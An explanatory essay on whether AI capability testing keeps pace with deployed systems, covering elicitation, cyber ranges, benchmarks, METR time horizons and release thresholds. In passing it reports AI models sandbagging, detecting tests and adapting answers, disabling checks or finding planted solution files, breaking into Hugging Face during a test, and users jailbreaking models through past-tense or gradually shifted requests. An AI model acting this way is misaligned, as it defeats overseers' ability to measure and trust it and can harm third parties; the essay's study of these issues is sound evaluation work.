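# Is AI capability testing keeping pace with what deployed systems can do?

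## What capability tests measure

A capability evaluation, or capability test, measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most current tests concern large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions and write software. A model connected to other programs can also carry out long tasks on its own, and is then called an AI agent.

Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many of these tests themselves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, run others, as do independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Testing is most useful before release, when a developer can still add protections or hold a model back. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes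 a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that leads up to the release decision.

Every test puts a model into conditions that an evaluator chose. How far the result carries over to deployment depends on how those conditions differ from the uncontrolled ones in which people use the model.

### One test from start to finish

Evaluators call the ability they want to measure the measurement construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to define the construct before they pick tasks, because the definition limits what they can later claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute already had tasks for single hacking skills, but it also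 wanted to know whether a model could carry an attack through a whole company network.

For its tests, the institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

A model by itself only produces text, so an evaluator also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A simple harness might take each command the model writes, run it in a computer terminal and return the output. Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, retries and computing power (compute). Asking for ten answers and keeping the best is also elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*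 cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A capability claim that omits the elicitation method is therefore only a claim about one testing configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the tasks used for the final result fits the prompts to those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using two to five tasks for early experiments and roughly 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

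Evaluators also set a compute limit, usually in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. Progress kept increasing with more tokens up to that limit, so the institute expects that a larger budget would have raised the score.

Mythos Preview then made ten attempts, since the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The institute found that it completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22. Ten attempts leave the true success rate uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for three successes runs from about 7% to 65%, and a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty.

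Before trusting a score, evaluators read transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning, actions and results in each run. A transcript may show, for instance, that the model found a solution file left in the test environment or disabled a check it was supposed to pass.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would fare against a well-defended target. Failures also need careful interpretation. The model did not complete another simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its skill with industrial systems remains largely unknown.

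### From question sets to open-world evaluations

Capability tests vary in realism, and simulated networks fall somewhere in the middle. Question sets, the oldest form of benchmark, are the least realistic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators score in the same way for every model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. Question sets are easy to run on each new model, but the institute finds the results hard to interpret. A right answer about a laboratory procedure does not establish that the model could help somebody carry it out.

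Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them or puts an upper bound on their abilities. If five models all score between 96% and 98%, evaluators cannot tell from those scores which is the strongest or how much harder a task each could manage.

Agent benchmarks test whether a model can carry out tasks rather than answer questions. In the widely used SWE-bench, the model receives a real bug from a software project and must edit the code to fix it, and automated tests then check whether the fix works. Tasks like these can be used to measure a model's time horizon, a metric that METR popularized. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes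 about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take five minutes or a day, because the hour describes the difficulty of the task.

In a simulated network, or cyber range, each step depends on earlier ones, so a model that cannot get past step nine is never tested on step twenty. Evaluators can reuse the range for later models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British institute also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* shows that the set-up helped the model, because the network is deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators provided the initial access.

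Human trials measure how well people perform with a model's help. An uplift study gives one group an AI model and another only the internet, and compares their results. The UK AI Security Institute ran one in which people without relevant expertise wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would imply about 54% in the AI group. Uplift studies directly test whether a model helps, which is what policymakers want to know, but they are slow and expensive, and a feasible protocol on paper is still some way from a finished experiment.

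An open-world evaluation gives an AI agent a long, real task, and people judge its performance by closely reading the record of its work rather than relying on an automatic score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant dealing with Apple's forms and review process. They allow people to step in when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website puzzle meant to block bots. Because the sample is often a single run, this method can show that an agent is able to do something, but it can't reliably rank agents and gives little idea of how often one would succeed.

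No single kind of test replaces the others. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks partly for evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money, but says these benchmarks cannot serve every purpose.

### Models, tendencies and systems

All of these tests concern capability, which is what a system can do, and not propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be capable of breaking into a server, for example, but whether it would try to when its user has only asked for a summary of a web page is a question of propensity. When a criminal uses a model, the risk depends mostly on capability and protections, because the criminal supplies the intention. Propensity also matters when a model causes harm without anyone asking it to.

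A model's behavior during a test can distort the measurement of its ability. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, even if it could do the task. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for severe risks, OpenAI would look for an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assume a cautiously high level of capability.

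A model also differs from a deployed system, which is a model as people use it, with its tools, permissions, compute, safeguards and users. The same model may answer questions in a chat window for one customer and run as a coding agent with a company's passwords for another. Safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitors that a developer adds to a released model, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent. Evaluators often switch them off to test what the model can do without them, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether they did. The model itself can also vary, because companies that host it may run compressed versions or let it process less text at a time. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that there are more sources of variation each time the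 scope widens, from a model to a system to groups of agents.

### How a test and real use come apart

Users may get more out of a model than its evaluators did by using more compute, building a better harness in the months after release, or running many agents at once instead of one. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities because it often cannot retrain a model for a task, does not use the maximum compute, and does not always build a special harness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly presents its results as a conservative lower bound because its tests used only one type of harness.

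Tests can also miss rare successes because a deployed model's users make far more attempts than testers do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts. Ten test runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing this, while a million attempts by the public would produce about a thousand successes.

Tests can also overstate what a model achieves in use. When evaluators switch off a model's safeguards, they measure capabilities that most customers cannot reach, though a customer who gets around the safeguards may. Evaluators also write clear and complete instructions, which customers often don't. The system that the model is told to attack may lack defences, as The Last Ones did. Outside the laboratory, cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a model into an existing workplace all reduce what it achieves. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough for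 a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a model can do well on the test without having the broader skill.

Some of these differences make test scores overstate what deployed systems can do, while others make scores understate it, and nobody can tell from a score alone which effect is larger. The terms below describe how tests relate to use.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
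|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | What a system has demonstrably done | Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, so it can. |
| Upper bound | A level that a system demonstrably does not exceed | To set one, an evaluator would need good evidence that no harness, budget or user gets the model any further. |
| Evaluation gap | The failure of test results to predict reliably what a system does in use | A model passes most coding tests, but the engineers at a firm reject most of its code. |
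| Testing lag | The time between a system first being able to do something and a test or review establishing that it can; negative if the test comes before release | Users gain an ability in March and evaluators document it in May: the lag is two months. |
| Evaluation awareness | A model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is under test | A model remarks in its reasoning that a company network looks artificial. |
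| Selection effect | A distortion that arises because the cases we see are not a fair sample of all cases | Published incidents include only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. |

### Why release decisions depend on the tests

Large developers publish safety policies that base the company's obligations on what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development,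 even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Thresholds are attractive because a model below one needs no further safety argument. If it cannot help with a serious attack even with its safeguards off, it hardly matters how well they work. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had also promised in its original policy to pause if adequate protections were not ready. The company replaced that approach in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is built around risk reports and external review.

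When a company releases a model because it tested below a threshold, the decision depends on the test's accuracy. If the test underestimates the model's capabilities, the company may release a dangerous model without the protections it needs. An overestimate wastes the company's time and deprives customers of some useful answers. Even a large error doesn't matter if the model is far below the threshold, but if it is close, testing with a better harness or a bigger token budget could reverse the decision. Showing that a model is below a threshold also requires an upper bound on its capabilities, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI itself regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

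Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the focus shifts to its safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first model to do so. The company had already begun rewriting its safety framework, Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company evaluates both models and safeguards during research, during use by its own staff and for outside release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A test result can therefore keep a model from employees as well as the public.

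There is still no settled answer on what the thresholds should measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed common industry limits, with proof of adequate safeguards required each time a model is about to cross one. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, one of the things elicitation draws out.

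## The argument that testing is catching up, and the case against it

Because release decisions depend on tests, it matters whether evaluators are learning what AI systems can do as quickly as developers are extending it. Journalists were describing a race in December 2024, in TIME's *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*. In September 2026, Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) still put the matter as a question. Several organizations have made parts of the case that evaluators are gaining ground, but no prominent advocate seems to have set out the whole of it. The following version is a reconstruction:

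1. Capability tests have become harder and more realistic.
2. They now reveal serious capabilities before general release.
3. Developers search their own records for what the tests missed, and publish what they find.
4. So less of what deployed systems can do remains unknown.

The improvement in tests is the easiest part of this argument to document. Older cybersecurity benchmarks set isolated tasks, such as a staged hacking challenge with a predictable solution. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes efforts to build tests closer to real conditions. The amount of testing has also grown. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful uses, had reports on 78 model releases in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by late 2026. The company keeps its test questions private to keep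 them out of training data. But some of its 17 benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold or how often agents cheat, rather than what a model can do.

Tests have also changed how companies release models. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives examples from 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because the model had become more capable in areas relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took extra precautions with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

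Supporters of the claim about internal records can point to the developers' 2026 disclosures and to a growing set of methods. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a procedure for analyzing a developer's internal incidents and a proposal for sharing the evidence with the public. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and it has AI agents look for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

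### The evaluation gap and the "evals gap"

A large international review supports the opposing view. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder to conduct because models more often recognized tests and exploited loopholes in them. News summaries went further, with Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* describing testing methods as lagging behind the systems. A test can become harder to run without falling further behind, so the stronger claim needs evidence comparing how fast testing and AI systems are improving.

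Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the evaluation gap. A benchmark may not measure the ability it is meant to, for instance when a multiple-choice format lets a model reach right answers through shortcuts. Good scores can also hide faults that only show up later. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm, and those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot think of everything. Other researchers, for example, got around models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

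These examples are good evidence that tests poorly predict how systems behave in use, but weaker evidence that systems can do more than tests have shown. Shortcuts on multiple-choice questions make a model look more capable than it is, while the warm models and the past-tense requests concern reliability and safeguards rather than capability. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio compared the speed of advances in AI with that of progress in managing the risks, which involves more than testing. The report also says that some problems have eased. More capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let more researchers study how such systems behave. Several governments have introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, though it is too early to judge them.

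*The Evals Gap* (2024), by the independent evaluator Apollo Research, had already described a shortage of tests. In most areas of risk, the existing tests amounted to spot checks. The paper warned that the number and quality of evaluations ("evals") needed for rigorous safety claims could outgrow the supply. One good suite could take a small research team months of full-time work. Many of the original 2,294 software problems in SWE-bench turned out to be unclear or unsolvable, and skilled engineers had to check problems by hand to produce a corrected version.

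Apollo Research expected the shortage to get worse without more effort. More capable models can do more things that need testing, and agents have to be tested on long, complicated tasks, while chatbots needed only questions. But Apollo also thought, as the optimists do, that enough money, people and time could close the gap. It recommended funding the development of tests, since running them is often only about a tenth of the work. For benchmarks, at least, the shortage remained in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes evaluations as "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

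### What a failed test can establish

More tests would help less if most of their results were failures, because a failure carries less information than a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A genuine success at a task gives evaluators a lower bound on the best performance that anyone could get from the model with existing methods. A failure sets an upper bound only if the evaluators can show that their elicitation was good enough to get close to that best performance, since another existing method might get a better result.

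A model's first test score can be far below the upper limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

An agent may also appear to fail because the test is faulty. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a project that used language models to audit agent benchmarks. Many apparent failures came from benchmark errors, such as instructions that pointed to the wrong file or graders that rejected valid answers.

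When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose evaluators were 30% confident beforehand that the model had it. If their methods would bring out such an ability four times in five, their confidence should fall to about 8%. If the methods would work only one time in five, it should fall only to about 26%. Apollo Research points out that evaluators have no principled way to quantify how hard they tried, so they can't tell which figure is closer. It compares the problem to jailbreaking, where users write prompts that get around a model's safety training. Developers try to jailbreak their models before release, yet users have still managed it within hours or days of almost every recent launch.

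For years, companies nevertheless relied on models' failures in tests to justify releasing them. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His forecast held up well. The companies that added protections in 2025 did so because, according to Bengio and colleagues, they could neither prove that their models posed the risk nor rule it out.

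Those releases therefore support the optimistic argument less than they first appear to. The tests could no longer convincingly rule out a dangerous ability, but they had not established one either. Adding protections was a sensible response, but it left the extent of the models' abilities unknown. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had met the Critical threshold is a better example, because the company reported finding a capability rather than being unable to rule one out.

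### Do the assumptions still hold?

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out what evaluators must assume before they can infer from an existing model's failure on test tasks that it is safe. They must assume that they have considered every way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good proxy for the dangerous ones, and that they have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

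Evaluators can't easily be confident that they have thought of every route. Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user may gradually change the context until the model gives help that it would have refused at the start. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators might eventually be justified in assuming they had covered every route to human misuse, if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers did. But an AI system acting on its own might find a route that no human had considered. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, which suggests that this concern was reasonable.

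A model's failure at a stand-in task is reassuring only if it means the model can't do the real one either. For example, a model that can't write code to exploit a flaw in a server might still get into a real server by finding an employee's password in a public file. Newer tests allow more such routes, but David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that evaluators are testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities".

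How thoroughly evaluators must elicit a model's capabilities depends on the threat. Against human attackers, they only need to elicit more than the attackers can. Evaluators have an advantage if they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training while the public has only monitored access. They lose that advantage with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because attackers can modify their own copy and take as long as they like.

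If the worry is that a model will act on its own, evaluators have to measure close to the limit of what it can do. This is much harder if the model deliberately underperforms. Further training on examples of a task may bring out a hidden ability, but nobody has examples of an attack that humans have yet to discover. OpenAI's finding that newer models more often detect tests and adapt their answers makes it harder than it was in 2024 to assume that models don't deliberately underperform. However, Barnett and Thiergart suggest, while calling it very uncertain, that models trained to work as agents may depend less on a special harness, so ordinary tests would reveal more of what they can do.

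Developers also want warning of what their next model will be able to do, so they look for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind this approach.

| Assumption about future models | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat. | A new model uses a route that nobody foresaw. |
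| The test tasks measure the precursor ability. | The ability appears in a form that the tasks do not cover. |
| The dangerous ability requires the precursor. | A model acquires the dangerous ability by another path. |
| Elicitation brings out the precursor. | A poor harness hides the warning sign. |
| The precursor appears early enough. | Both abilities appear together, or between two rounds of testing. |
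| Evaluators track everything that improves capability. | A new training method produces gains that they did not count. |
| Their forecasts are accurate. | Progress is faster than their models predict. |

Recent experience counts against at least the last two. According to Bengio and colleagues, major gains in 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, so tracking only the size of those runs would have missed much of the progress. Forecasting has been difficult even over a few weeks. One forecaster predicted in January how long the software tasks that AI could complete would become during the year, and by early March the prediction already looked too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). One miss doesn't prove that forecasting is hopeless, but underestimating progress leaves evaluators with less warning.

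### What would count as catching up

The optimistic argument concludes that the gap is shrinking between what deployed systems can do and what tests have established they can do. But its premises, that tests are better, warnings come earlier and developers publish more, are all about testing. Even if these are true, the gap will still widen if systems gain capabilities faster than tests establish them.

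Suppose experts draw up a list of 100 hacking tasks. At the start of the year, deployed systems can do 40 of them, and tests have shown that they can do 30. By the end of the year, the systems can do 70, and tests have shown 50. The number of unrecognized abilities has doubled from 10 to 20, and their share of what the systems can do has risen from 25% to 29%. Yet evaluators have confirmed 20 new abilities, which would look like excellent progress to anyone who read their publications. In practice, observers can see the number of confirmed abilities as it grows, but they learn only later, if at all, how much the systems could do at the time.

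Counting tasks on a fixed list makes the subtraction look easier than it is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write a similar gap as an equation, AI's capability minus society's capacity to control it, and concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, because capability has no scale with equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether a rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%.

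Without equal units, it may be impossible to say whether a gap has grown. If D rises from 4 to 9 on some scale while T rises from 2 to 6, the gap grows from 2 to 3. Taking the square root of each number keeps every ranking the same, so the new scale fits the rankings equally well, but on this scale the gap shrinks from 0.59 to 0.55.

Measuring time horizons in minutes gives equal units of time, but not necessarily equal units of ability. METR estimated the 50% time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If ability rose in proportion to minutes, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined.

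Claims about acceleration have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Many newer benchmarks focus on mathematics and coding, where these models are strongest. If scores on those benchmarks are more sensitive to small improvements, part of the measured acceleration may be an artifact of the benchmarks.

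Testing lag avoids some of this trouble because it measures the time between when a system could first do something and when a test or review established that it could. On a graph of capability against time, D minus T is the vertical distance between two curves, and the lag is the horizontal distance. Stretching the capability axis changes D minus T but not the lag.

In the hacking example, suppose deployed systems gain the listed abilities at a steady 2.5 a month, and tests establish them in the same order. The tests establish the 30th ability at the start of the year, four months after the systems gained it, and the 50th at the end of the year, eight months after the systems gained it. The lag has doubled, and evaluators can measure this without deciding how much harder the 50th task is than the 30th.

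Lag has its own weaknesses as a measure. Someone still has to choose which abilities to track, and evaluators may have to go back and test older models to find out when a system first had one. Recent lags also look too short. By December, an ability that appeared in January could show a lag of up to eleven months, but one that appeared in November can show a month at most, and abilities that nobody has discovered yet are missing from the figures. A fair comparison would give each group of abilities the same waiting time and count those still undiscovered at the end. The consequences can also get worse while the lag holds steady, because evaluators can miss more in three months when models are improving quickly.

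People also disagree about when the lag begins. It is usually measured from public release, but Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model can already cause harm during training or internal testing. If a company begins using a model internally in March, discovers a dangerous ability in May and releases the model in June, the lag is two months measured from the start of internal use and minus one month measured from release.

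### What each side predicts

A rise in the number of disclosures could mean that testing is catching up or that it isn't, because developers will have more to publish if they search more thoroughly or if their systems surprise them more often. Other evidence should distinguish between these explanations.

| Observation | If testing is catching up | If testing still lags |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators retest a released model with better tools and more compute. | They find little that the original tests missed. | They often find much higher performance. |
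| Researchers introduce a harder benchmark. | It still separates the best models several releases later. | Models reach the top before it has informed many decisions. |
| A deployed system does something alarming. | Evaluators had usually established the ability beforehand. | Evaluators usually learn of the ability from the incident. |
| Developers repeat the same search on comparable records from newer models. | They find fewer abilities that tests had missed. | They find as many as before, or more. |
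| Outsiders compare test results with performance in use. | Predictions get better with each generation of models. | Predictions stay as poor as they were, or get worse. |
| Researchers measure testing lag after equal waiting times. | The lag gets shorter. | The lag stays the same or gets longer. |

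## Benchmarks: how soon models outgrow them

If testing is catching up, a hard new benchmark should still separate the best models several releases after it appears. Three recent tests give mixed but mostly discouraging evidence. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions and requires it to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these games, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The third test is Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January to measure time horizons.

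The launch scores below for the first two benchmarks come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both of the latest scores belong to Astra, which OpenAI presented in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Launch | Best result at launch | Latest result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5%, on the original 50 problems | 98% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 | 14 months |
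| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness; 99.9% with one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning | Under 6 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | "At least 16 hours" in May 2026 (an early Claude Mythos Preview) | Just over 3 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed useful the longest. It came out before GPT-5 and lasted more than a year, until Astra solved all but one of the corrected problems. ARC-AGI-3 can still measure improvement, but only on the standard harness. Models outgrew METR's suite fastest, although METR had just doubled the number of long tasks in it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated".

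A top score doesn't mean that a model has mastered everything the benchmark stands for. The ARC Prize Foundation does not treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules. A formula that Epoch AI used to combine mathematics benchmarks shows why a saturated test stops separating strong models. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

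P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. If the model is already four units above the question, the same improvement raises its chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 43 questions, nobody could distinguish that from luck.

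Combining benchmarks helps because harder ones can still be informative when easier ones no longer are. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's combined index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Astra leads in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Evaluators can therefore still rank the leading models, but they cannot use such an index to identify what none of these models can do. The index also depends on a supply of new tests, and Epoch AI found that a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models limited its study of acceleration.

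### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method was supposed to avoid some of these problems by expressing ability in human working time instead of a percentage. It relies on a finding in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has five main steps:

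1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 of them.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
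3. It chooses a harness using a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores them where necessary.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a simple version of such a curve, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

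METR needs long tasks to distinguish this model from one with a 24-hour horizon. On one-hour tasks, the two would succeed about 92% and 96% of the time, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide. On 24-hour tasks, they would succeed about 33% and 50% of the time. Long tasks therefore provide most of the useful information about strong models, but METR has few of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

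Running a model many times on the same task doesn't solve this. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks. If a model either always or never solves each of five tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of around 22 percentage points, more than the difference between the two models above.

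The resulting uncertainty is large. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the published ranges alone aren't enough to conclude that Mythos Preview was better. A direct comparison would be more precise, since both models faced the same tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

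These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty about human times. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

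The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each version. If every human time is too short by the same factor, each model's horizon changes but the growth rate does not. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's data thus support a claim of rapid growth much better than they support any particular figure for a leading model, but safety thresholds depend on how capable a particular model is.

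METR could add longer tasks, but Cotra doubts that length will keep working as a measure of difficulty. Debugging a small program is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project can be divided into pieces, and an AI agent that can do each piece may be able to do the whole. METR already excludes the obvious cases, such as a thousand separate one-hour problems presented as a 1,000-hour task, but most real projects fall somewhere between that and a single indivisible task. Cotra also points to agents that have written a web browser or a compiler, imperfectly, from very precise specifications. These projects would have taken people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons.

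### Chan's argument about upper bounds

Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concluded in early 2026 that it was becoming hard to use benchmarks to set upper bounds on what models can do. Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 80% of METR's tasks and reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out AI Safety Level 4, one of the company's higher tiers of dangerous capability. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said that Claude could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

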